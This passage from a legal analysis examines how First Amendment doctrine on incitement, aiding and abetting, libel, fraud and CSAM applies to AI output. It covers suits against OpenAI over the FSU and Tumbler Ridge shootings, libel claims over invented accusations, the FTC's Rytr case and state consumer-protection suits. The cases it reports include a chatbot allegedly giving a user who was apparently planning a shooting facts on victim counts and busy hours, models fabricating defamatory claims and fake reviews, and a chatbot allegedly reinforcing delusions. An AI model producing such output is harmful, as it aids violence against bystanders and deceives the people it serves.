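A model may also encourage a user to commit a crime, which makes the law of incitement relevant. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a Klan leader had told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set the present test, under which speech is incitement only if the speaker intends lawless action that is both imminent and likely. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court protected a demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because he had not called for imminent action.

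A chatbot that urged an armed and furious user to go inside and start shooting might meet incitement's requirements of imminence and likelihood, but it would be hard to say that anyone had directed the words toward causing violence. An AI company could almost never be guilty of incitement, though a person can be if they have a model write a call to storm a courthouse tonight and post it to a waiting crowd.

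Much dangerous output, however, only explains how to do something, without advocating it. The relevant category is speech integral to criminal conduct, which began with *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it agree to stop selling to nonunion peddlers. That agreement would have violated Missouri's antitrust law, and a state court ordered the picketing to stop. The Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that illegal conduct doesn't become lawful because people carry it out partly through words.

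*United States v. Hansen* (2023) shows how intent limits this category. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to reside in the country illegally. Hansen argued that the law was overbroad because it could cover a grandmother who tells her grandson to stay. Justice Barrett, writing for seven justices, read "encourage or induce" in its criminal-law sense, which covers only solicitation (asking for a crime) and facilitation, also called aiding and abetting (helping with one). Both require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act, so the law didn't cover the grandmother and wasn't overbroad. A legislature that forbids AI models to "facilitate" crime without requiring anyone to intend the crime can't rely on *Hansen* in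 the same way.

The best precedent for a suit against the supplier of instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1997. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual of about 130 pages for would-be contract killers. James Perry bought it and followed its instructions closely when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The woman's former husband had hired him for a share of the son's money. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting, but a trial judge dismissed the suit because the book did not incite imminent violence under *Brandenburg*.

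The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not a publisher that deliberately helps people commit murder. But Paladin had made an unusual concession to get a ruling on the legal question, stipulating that it intended criminals to use the book and knew they would. The court suggested that without such intent the First Amendment might bar liability, because a publisher can foresee that somebody will misuse almost any factual book. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided what it had actually intended.

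Modern providers make no concession like Paladin's. They sell a general service, usually forbid criminal use and train their models to refuse it. They can also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided and abetted a terrorist attack merely by letting the Islamic State use their platforms on the same terms as everyone else. Unlike those platforms, a chatbot writes the answer itself, but aiding and abetting still requires that someone at the company intend to help.

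### The Florida State University suit

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, with first-degree murder, and he has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026.

Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) describes several months of chats. Ikner told ChatGPT he was lonely and depressed, and at one point it advised him to see a therapist. He discussed Hitler and earlier school shootings, and uploaded photographs of guns. He asked how many victims it takes for a school shooting to make national news, and ChatGPT answered that three or more deaths was often enough and that fewer could suffice if children were involved. He also asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT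 answered weekday lunchtimes, between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. The shooting began at about 11:57. Joshi alleges that anyone following the conversations would have realized he was planning an attack, yet the system never flagged them for human review.

The answer about lunchtime tests these categories. A friend who knew of the plan and gave Ikner the busiest hours to help him would be an accomplice to murder, but the university could print the same sentence on its website without legal risk. Because the words are the same in both cases, the speech is unprotected only if the person supplying it knows what it is for and wants to help.

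Joshi writes that ChatGPT's part "amounted to it co-conspiring" with Ikner, but her legal claims, which include gross negligence, defective design, negligent design and failure to warn, mostly avoid the question of intent. She argues that OpenAI built a product to keep users engaged and could have made a safer one. Her complaint names no individual at the company, while Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in the same court, names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

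OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A spokesperson had already said that ChatGPT gave facts available from public sources and did not promote illegal activity (LegalReader). In a motion against three other suits over the shooting, OpenAI also argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi replied that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). As of early December 2026, no ruling on either motion had been reported.

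Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on similar grounds, describing the answers as neutral information given in reply to questions that were not obviously murderous. That description is plainly right about the lunch hours. It is less convincing about the question of how many victims make the news, because the user had uploaded pictures of guns and kept returning to school shootings. Together, the messages might well have alarmed a human reader. But Joshi's own complaint is that no human read them, which makes it very difficult to show that OpenAI intended to help with a murder or even knew of one.

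Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation and said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. The state has since filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. But a person who gave Ikner those answers would face murder charges only if prosecutors thought that person had understood the plan and meant to further it. The attorney general's remark assumes this understanding and intent, which would be the hardest part to prove.

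A related set of cases may test the company's knowledge more directly. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and victims and their families have sued OpenAI in the United States for negligence and aiding and abetting. The company moved to dismiss on December 7, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It denied having the special duty that California's highest court recognized in *Tarasoff* (1976) for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

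Those numbers are good evidence that OpenAI did not intend to help her, but they are less helpful in showing whether it had warning signs. OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had flagged and banned her account in June 2025, and that its staff had considered alerting Canadian police. The plaintiffs can therefore point to people at the company who had seen a danger, which Joshi so far cannot. Staff could see that a user was dangerous without wanting to help her, so this evidence supports the negligence claim much better than the aiding and abetting claim.

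### How libel courts look for fault

Libel plaintiffs must prove fault, so their suits offer some evidence of how judges handle false statements that no human wrote. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT said that Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, was a defendant accused of embezzlement. Riehl checked, found the error and published nothing, but Walters sued OpenAI for libel in Georgia.

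OpenAI first argued that a statement nobody had believed could not harm anyone's reputation, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Radio Host's Libel Lawsuit*. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), it added that Walters was a nationally known public figure and that the mistake was obvious. By the following spring, it was also relying on its warnings to users, which it called "repeated, prominent, clear, and specific", according to Johnson's *ChatGPT Output Can't Be Defamation, OpenAI Tells Ga. Court* (2025).

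Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had suffered no damages he could recover. Her discussion of fault matters more for other cases. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make false statements. Cason answered that this would make a provider liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and OpenAI had offered evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. Walters also had to meet the stricter standard for public figures, which required more than OpenAI's general awareness that the model makes mistakes, and he could not show that anyone there knew the statement was false or doubted it.

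Cason therefore looked for fault among people at the company, not in ChatGPT itself. Her decision comes from one state trial court, and the facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI because the only reader was not fooled. Her reliance on warnings may not apply to other cases either, since a newspaper could hardly escape liability for a false story by printing on every page that its articles may contain errors.

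Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programs, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that its AI models generated false accusations against him, including one of sexual assault, and kept producing falsehoods after he complained. As a public figure, he too has to prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls his theory for proving this "sensational" because it involves a chatbot that allegedly "rats out its maker".

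A chatbot's account of Google's motives seems to be poor evidence of them, since a model that can invent a sexual assault can also invent a corporate plot. Starbuck's complaints to the company are much more promising evidence. Once a responsible employee has read that a model is producing a particular false accusation, the company can no longer say it knew only that the model made errors in general. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, so his case did not raise this point.

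A rule based on notice also has drawbacks, since a provider can't correct a sentence in a model the way an editor corrects an article. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever an answer would have included certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom it had earlier invented a harassment allegation. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the libel, but also from making true statements about him or anyone else with his name.

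### Asking whether the design was careless

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), point out that a law that depends on intent may end up exempting AI, because software has no intentions. They propose that courts instead apply objective standards to the people and companies that build and use it. A court would ask whether a provider had taken reasonable care to reduce the risk of defamatory or dangerous output, much as it asks whether a carmaker took reasonable care with the brakes. Florida's attorney general also wants to make companies liable. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, the proposed legislation would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes.

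The case for this approach is strongest in libel. The Constitution already allows a private person to recover actual damages from a negligent speaker, so a court can consider whether a chatbot was carelessly designed without creating a new standard. Walters lost on negligence because he offered no evidence of a better design, but another plaintiff might offer some.

For threats and criminal advice, the proposal conflicts with the reasons courts have given for requiring intent. In *Counterman*, the Supreme Court rejected negligence because it makes cautious people suppress lawful speech, and a company facing thousands of suits is more cautious than most people. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers of a mushroom encyclopedia ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to treat the book's ideas as a defective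 product or to make the publisher check them. If a jury could find a provider negligent for answering a factual question that one user in a million will misuse, the provider's safest policy would be to refuse to answer it for anyone.

Ayres and Balkin could answer that the software itself has no speech to chill, and that reasonable care includes weighing the value of lawful answers against the risk. The first point leaves out users' interest in the answers. The second is better, but it leaves the weighing to a jury that has just heard about a massacre, and the Supreme Court in *Stevens* was hostile to letting even legislatures weigh the value of speech against its harms.

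Much depends on what the plaintiff says the company should have done. Joshi's list of safer designs includes a standing instruction not to explain how to shoot someone in the head. That instruction restricts content, and it would also deny the explanation to a forensic pathologist or a crime writer. She also proposes that the system send high-risk conversations to a human reviewer. This leaves every answer available, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the claim punishes speech. But people who know that an employee may read their chats will ask fewer questions about suicide or extremism.

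A recklessness standard tied to specific warnings would keep more of the protection of intent rules. A plaintiff would have to prove that responsible people knew of a particular dangerous pattern, had a workable way to reduce it and chose not to. That would probably cover the company with fifty complaints about threats on file, and it would exclude the company where no one expected the model's output. It might not help Joshi unless she finds evidence that OpenAI's staff had seen conversations like Ikner's and decided to do nothing. It would also depart significantly from *Hansen* on aiding and abetting, because a company can recklessly ignore the risk of a murder without intending that anyone commit one.

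## How far does the power to punish fraud reach?

Fraud, like threats and libel, depends on what the speaker knew. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court summarized what the state must prove under Illinois law. It must show that the defendant made a false statement about an important fact, knew it was false, meant it to mislead the listener and succeeded. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than most civil suits require. Other fraud laws differ. Federal prosecutors, for example, can charge a scheme to defraud people by email even if nobody falls for it.

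A swindler who uses a chatbot to write love letters to a widow and then persuades her to wire him $5,000 for a plane ticket has committed fraud under any of these laws. The harder cases involve lies that cheat nobody and companies whose tools help other people cheat.

### Most lies are legal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three.

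Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the government's argument that false statements as such have no First Amendment protection. Earlier opinions had called falsehoods worthless, but those cases involved fraud, defamation or some other recognized harm. If a lie alone were enough, he reasoned, the government could make a list of subjects on which lying was a crime. He also thought officials could expose impostors by publishing a database of real medal winners. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result but applied intermediate scrutiny. He suggested that a narrower statute, perhaps one requiring proof of specific harm, might be valid. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower statute that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

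A state therefore can't ban AI-generated falsehoods in general. A chatbot that invents a medieval battle for a student's essay hasn't defrauded anyone, and the same rule is a serious obstacle to laws against election deepfakes. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* notes that AI-generated images can be fraudulent or defamatory, but that there is no separate exception for realistic pictures of things that didn't happen. States still have some room to argue, because no opinion in *Alvarez* had five votes. A state defending a law against a narrow class of harmful, easily checked falsehoods would probably ask for Breyer's more lenient test.

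### What the charity cases allowed

The closest precedents for regulating AI through the fraud category concern charitable fundraising. Fundraising is lawful, but some people use it to defraud donors, and several governments tried to prevent this in advance. The First Amendment protects requests for donations because they usually come with information and arguments about a cause.

The village of Schaumburg, Illinois, barred charities from soliciting unless they spent at least 75 percent of their receipts directly on charitable purposes. Salaries, commissions and administrative costs didn't count. The village argued that a group with higher costs was really a business and committed fraud by calling itself a charity. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980). An organization that does research or advocacy may spend most of its money on staff because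 the staff do the charitable work. The village could instead punish misrepresentations directly.

Maryland similarly barred charities from spending more than 25 percent of what they raised on expenses, but it offered a waiver if the limit would effectively prevent a charity from raising money. The Court struck this law down too, in *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984). The waiver didn't help a charity whose costs were high because it chose to spread information while fundraising, or because its cause was unpopular.

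North Carolina used a sliding scale to regulate professional fundraisers' fees. A fee of up to 20 percent of receipts counted as reasonable. A fee between 20 and 35 percent was unreasonable if the state showed that the campaign involved no advocacy or information. Above 35 percent, the law presumed the fee unreasonable, and the fundraiser had to justify it. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court held that this scheme, too, violated the First Amendment, because fundraisers running expensive campaigns would risk having to prove in court that their fees were fair. The Court also struck down a requirement that fundraisers tell people, before asking for money, what share of the previous year's donations had reached charity, reasoning that many listeners would hang up.

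Illinois took a different approach in *Madigan*. VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans, had hired fundraising companies that kept 85 percent of what Illinois donors gave, or slightly more than $6 million of the about $7.1 million collected between 1987 and 1995. According to the state, the companies' callers promised that donations would pay for Thanksgiving food baskets, job training and rent for disabled veterans. A caller told one woman who asked about expenses that 90 percent or more went to the veterans.

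The Illinois courts dismissed the fraud claims because they saw the suit as another limit on fees. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Under the laws in *Schaumburg*, *Munson* and *Riley*, a fundraiser with high costs could have broken the law even if everything it told donors was true. In *Madigan*, the state had to prove that the companies had deliberately lied. The 85 percent fee could help prove the lie, but it was not itself the offense. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the parts of the complaint attacking the fee as excessive would have failed on their own, since an attorney general can't use lawsuits to impose limits that the Constitution forbids legislators to enact.

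The Constitution therefore allows a government to punish fraud that it proves case by case, but not to ban protected speech because it has a feature common in fraud. Lawyers call such a ban prophylactic. Suppose a state prohibits chatbots from writing any email in a bank's name. Thieves send such emails, but so do banks, and companies write imitation ones to train their employees to spot fraud. Under the charity cases, the state could prosecute a thief and use his prompts as evidence of intent, but it would struggle to defend the ban.

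A preventive rule with a closer connection to fraud might still survive, because the Court rejected the percentages partly for being poor evidence of fraud. Software that only copies a bank's login page and collects passwords has much less in common with an environmental charity than a general chatbot does. A court might also decide that a voice-cloning tool deserves less protection than an appeal for a cause.

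*Madigan* also left some preventive rules in place. Almost all states make charities and professional fundraisers register and report their costs, and Ginsburg described these requirements with approval, noting that the companies had not challenged them. A state can publish the reports for donors to check. But in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's demand that charities disclose their major donors to the attorney general, because the state collected donor names from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to start fraud investigations. A rule requiring AI companies to report on known scams would be easier to defend than one requiring them to hand over records about every user.

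### Deception without proof of a lie

Consumer protection law gives regulators considerably more power than the fraud cases suggest. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller knew the claim was false, or that anyone believed it. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

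The penalties are correspondingly milder. For a first violation of section 5, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and can fine the company if it disobeys the order. States have similar statutes, and some allow fines for a first violation. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one where the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

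The First Amendment permits this because it gives commercial speech, which mainly means advertising, weaker protection than other speech. Under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), misleading advertisements have no protection. The government may restrict truthful ones if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may also require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information to prevent deception. A rule like the one the Court struck down in *Riley* might therefore be valid for a company selling vacuum cleaners.

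For AI companies, the reach of the power to punish fraud depends largely on whether a statement is advertising. A provider's claim that its chatbot gives accurate medical advice is advertising, because it is an attempt to sell the chatbot. The chatbot's answer to a question about chest pain usually isn't, because it doesn't offer the user anything for sale. Charging a subscription fee doesn't make the answer advertising, since people also pay for newspapers and novels. Some chatbot answers are part of a sale, though. If an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, a regulator could treat the answer much like a misleading sign at the ticket counter.

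### Cloned voices

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded the next month by ruling that AI-cloned voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act generally requires the recipient's consent for calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 per call if the violation was deliberate.

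This rule requires no proof of deception, so it covers an honest reminder from a dentist as well as a call imitating a president's voice. Its main purpose is to protect people from unwanted calls, and it doesn't depend on what the caller says. That distinguishes it from the prophylactic rules that failed in the charity cases, though it may resemble them. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an exception for calls collecting government debts because it favored one subject, but left the general restriction on robocalls in place. The precedent supports rules on how a synthetic voice reaches people's telephones, but offers little support for a rule on which voices software may create.

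The FCC's ruling is also less secure than it was in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private suits don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of the 1991 act. Those courts will probably still agree that a cloned voice is artificial. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for the cloned voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state election crimes in 2025.

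### Who answers for the tool?

The FTC adopted a rule in 2024 against impersonating a business or a government agency. Such impersonation was already deceptive under section 5, but the rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds for a first violation. At the same time, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of private individuals, citing the danger of AI-generated voices and images. It also proposed holding suppliers liable for providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, impostors would use.

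An earlier draft of the supplier provision had no such knowledge requirement, and businesses objected that it could punish companies that were unaware of a fraud. The revised version partly addresses that objection. Supporters can also point out that a voice-cloning company is much easier to find than a swindler abroad who uses its service. But "reason to know" is a loose standard for a general tool. If general awareness of misuse were enough, a company's safest course would be to stop cloning voices for audiobook narrators and people who have lost their speech.

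The FTC's 2024 case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, raised the same issue. One of the tool's features generated customer reviews. The agency alleged that these reviews contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had entered, and that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. It accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the means to deceive. Rytr settled by agreeing to stop offering any service for generating reviews, and the FTC approved the settlement in December 2024 over two commissioners' dissents.

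One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, then became FTC chairman. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC withdrew the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

Under the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier may be liable for a customer's deception if it wrote the deceptive marketing itself, sold something inherently deceptive, or knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the product to break the law. The agency found that the allegations against Rytr met none of these conditions. In its 2024 complaint, it had not identified one false review that a customer had published, and it had acknowledged that an honest customer could use the tool to draft a review and then edit it. Ferguson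 had warned in his dissent that the theory behind the complaint would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters.

On the evidence in the complaint, the withdrawal seems right. The settlement banned a whole kind of writing because some people might misuse it, which is close to what Schaumburg did to charities. But the comparison with pencils goes too far, because a pencil doesn't invent details of a hotel stay that never happened. A customer who orders thousands of reviews is also probably not describing his own purchases. The FTC could have investigated whether those customers were posting the reviews and whether Rytr knew. It could also have pursued the customers under a separate 2024 rule against fake reviews.

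Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes the decision as a move away from cases based on speculative misuse by customers. That leaves the FTC free to act when a supplier knows of actual misuse. The order is an agency's reading of its own statute, issued with Rytr's consent, not a court's ruling on the First Amendment. A future commission could return to the 2024 theory, and state attorneys general could try it without the FTC's permission.

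The FTC remains willing to act against AI companies for what they tell customers about their own products. In its Rytr order, it cited its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed like a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1, 2026, mainly under the state's consumer protection statute. The *Complaint*'s ten counts mix objections to OpenAI's advertising with objections to ChatGPT's answers. One way to separate the two kinds of objection is to ask which counts would remain if OpenAI had never described ChatGPT as safe or reliable.

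Two counts against OpenAI, one for deceptive practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, depend mostly on such descriptions. The state quotes a post saying that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", statements that safety is central to the company's mission, and Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It alleges that OpenAI knew its product often gave false or dangerous information, and cites a study in which about 45 percent of chatbot answers about world events contained errors. It adds that the advertisements didn't mention such mistakes.

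These claims have the strongest legal basis, though some of the quotations are stronger evidence than others. A reasonable buyer probably doesn't take the line about experts literally, and a company's description of its mission is hard to prove false. The statement about teenagers is more specific, and parents might well rely on it. Florida could test it by comparing what the default settings blocked with what the company knew. OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes should help the company defend against the claim about errors. They help less on safety, because a parent who reads that a chatbot may get facts wrong wouldn't expect it to encourage self-harm.

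OpenAI could also argue that its essays on AI safety are part of a public debate and not advertising. Nike made a similar argument about its statements on factory conditions. California's highest court rejected it in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), and the U.S. Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without ruling on the question. Telling parents on social media that a product is safe for teenagers is much more clearly advertising than publishing an essay on the future of AI.

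In the fraud count, Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT isn't safe for teenagers. That standard is enough under the consumer protection statute, but fraud ordinarily requires knowledge. Florida alleges elsewhere that OpenAI's scientists warned of dangers and that Altman pushed to release the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. It will probably need documents or testimony showing that the people responsible for the safety claims knew of those warnings.

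Most of the other counts would remain even if OpenAI had never advertised. Florida accuses the company of selling a product that makes "tips on eating disorders, self-harm, and mass murder" readily available. It brings claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. A separate count concerns the collection of children's data. Neither the fraud category nor the weaker protection of advertising supports the claims about ChatGPT's answers, because those answers usually aren't offers to sell anything. OpenAI can raise the defenses it has used in the Florida State University suits, including that ChatGPT isn't a product. If a court decides the answers are speech, Florida will need another justification for holding the company liable for their content.

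A claim about how ChatGPT talks falls between the two groups. Florida alleges that the chatbot deceives people by using "I" and emotional language as if it were human. The state cites an experiment in which participants judged an OpenAI model to be human more often than the actual person. But those participants didn't know which of their partners was the machine, whereas people who open ChatGPT know they are using software. The allegation is more convincing for young children, or for users who have become delusional over months of conversation.

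### What the states are asking for

*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman to state court in September. On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. The state also wants the court to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the suit and the motion as undecided.

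An order against false safety claims would follow *Madigan* closely if the state first showed which claims were misleading. A ban on use by minors goes well beyond deception, because it would also stop a 16-year-old from getting help with algebra. The state argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits and asked the government to "tie them to the mast". Even if so, OpenAI can't give up its users' right to receive information. The request about new models may raise fewer speech concerns, since building a model isn't obviously speech. But it is a strange remedy for misleading advertisements, which OpenAI could simply change.

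Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Seven have Republican attorneys general (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) and the eighth is Arizona, according to the Platformer report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Each state filed in its own courts under its own consumer protection law. Their central deception claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks. They also object to ChatGPT's outputs, alleging that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

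The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand would put the burden of proof on the company, as North Carolina did with fundraisers who charged high fees, although those fundraisers were plainly engaged in protected speech.

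Groups that disagree about new AI laws agree that existing laws apply to AI. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed the state's suit and said that no law has an AI exemption. FIRE likewise wants officials to enforce existing fraud and defamation law before they write new restrictions. But the state suits show how broadly states can use a general consumer protection statute. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's complaint to serve as a model for other plaintiffs and to suggest targets for legislation, whether or not the state wins.

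The suits could also change AI products without any ruling on the First Amendment. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued OpenAI. If OpenAI settles too, it may accept limits on ChatGPT's answers that a legislature could not have imposed. Rytr similarly gave up its review feature before any judge had considered whether the FTC could require it to do so.

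## When is AI-generated child sexual abuse material outside the First Amendment?

The legal status of CSAM depends first on whether a real child was involved in making the picture, whereas liability for threats, libel and fraud depends mainly on what the speaker knew or meant. Two pictures can look the same, yet one may be unprotected and the other protected because only the first shows a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court described the unprotected category as "pornography produced with real children".

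Image models can produce sexual pictures of children who don't exist. To punish people for these pictures, a government usually has to rely on obscenity law. Obscenity is harder to prove than child pornography, and since 1969 governments have not been able to punish people merely for possessing obscene material in their own homes.

### Five reasons for a separate category

Paul Ferber owned a bookstore in Manhattan and sold an undercover officer two films of young boys in sexual acts. New York prohibited the sale of such films whether or not they were obscene. The state's highest court overturned his conviction because the law could also apply to medical books and educational material.

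The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) and gave five reasons for treating CSAM as a category of its own. A federal appeals court restated them in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026), an opinion on AI images. First, the state has an interest "of surpassing importance" in preventing the sexual exploitation of children. Second, the pictures are a permanent record of the abuse, and their circulation hurts the child again. Third, sales give people a financial motive to produce more. Fourth, the pictures have very little value, if any. Fifth, earlier decisions had excluded other classes of speech from protection, so a new exclusion was consistent with them.

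Most of this reasoning doesn't fit a picture of an invented child. Making the picture abuses nobody, it records no abuse, and selling it doesn't pay for any. The point about low value might still apply, but *Stevens* later held that low value alone doesn't justify a new exception. *Ferber* also noted that an artist who needed such a scene could lawfully use an adult who looked younger, or simulate it. Twenty years later, the Court treated that passage as part of *Ferber*'s reasoning, which assumed that pictures made without children would stay legal.

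### Obscenity and the home

If a picture falls outside *Ferber*, its First Amendment protection usually depends on whether it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), an obscene work must meet all three of the following conditions. It must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one, as the average person would judge it under contemporary community standards. It must depict, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the law specifically defines. It must also lack serious value.

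Jurors apply local standards to the first two conditions but not to the third, as Hall and Carpenter (2026) explain in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written for a client convicted over cartoons. The same picture could therefore be obscene in one district and lawful in another, and nobody knows for certain until a court rules. Judges can overrule a jury that goes too far, as the Supreme Court did in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974). Most realistic sexual pictures of children would probably be found obscene anyway. Hall and Carpenter concede that most judges and juries would find nearly all CSAM obscene.

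Under obscenity law, unlike CSAM law, a state cannot punish private possession at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed. Georgia argued that it could protect a person's mind from the effects of obscenity, and the Court answered that a state had no business telling a man alone in his house what to read or watch. Later decisions kept the right narrow, holding that it does not cover buying obscene material, importing it or carrying it across state lines.

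In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in a man's home, and he invoked *Stanley*. The Court held that the state could forbid possession of such photographs even at home. In the Court's view, Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures by destroying the market for such images, not to control the man's thoughts. The Court added that the photographs were a lasting record of the abuse, and that evidence suggested pedophiles used such material to seduce other children.

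*Stanley* and *Osborne* leave open whether an obscene AI image that shows no real child is closer to the film in *Stanley* or the photographs in *Osborne*.

### What the Court decided about virtual images in 2002

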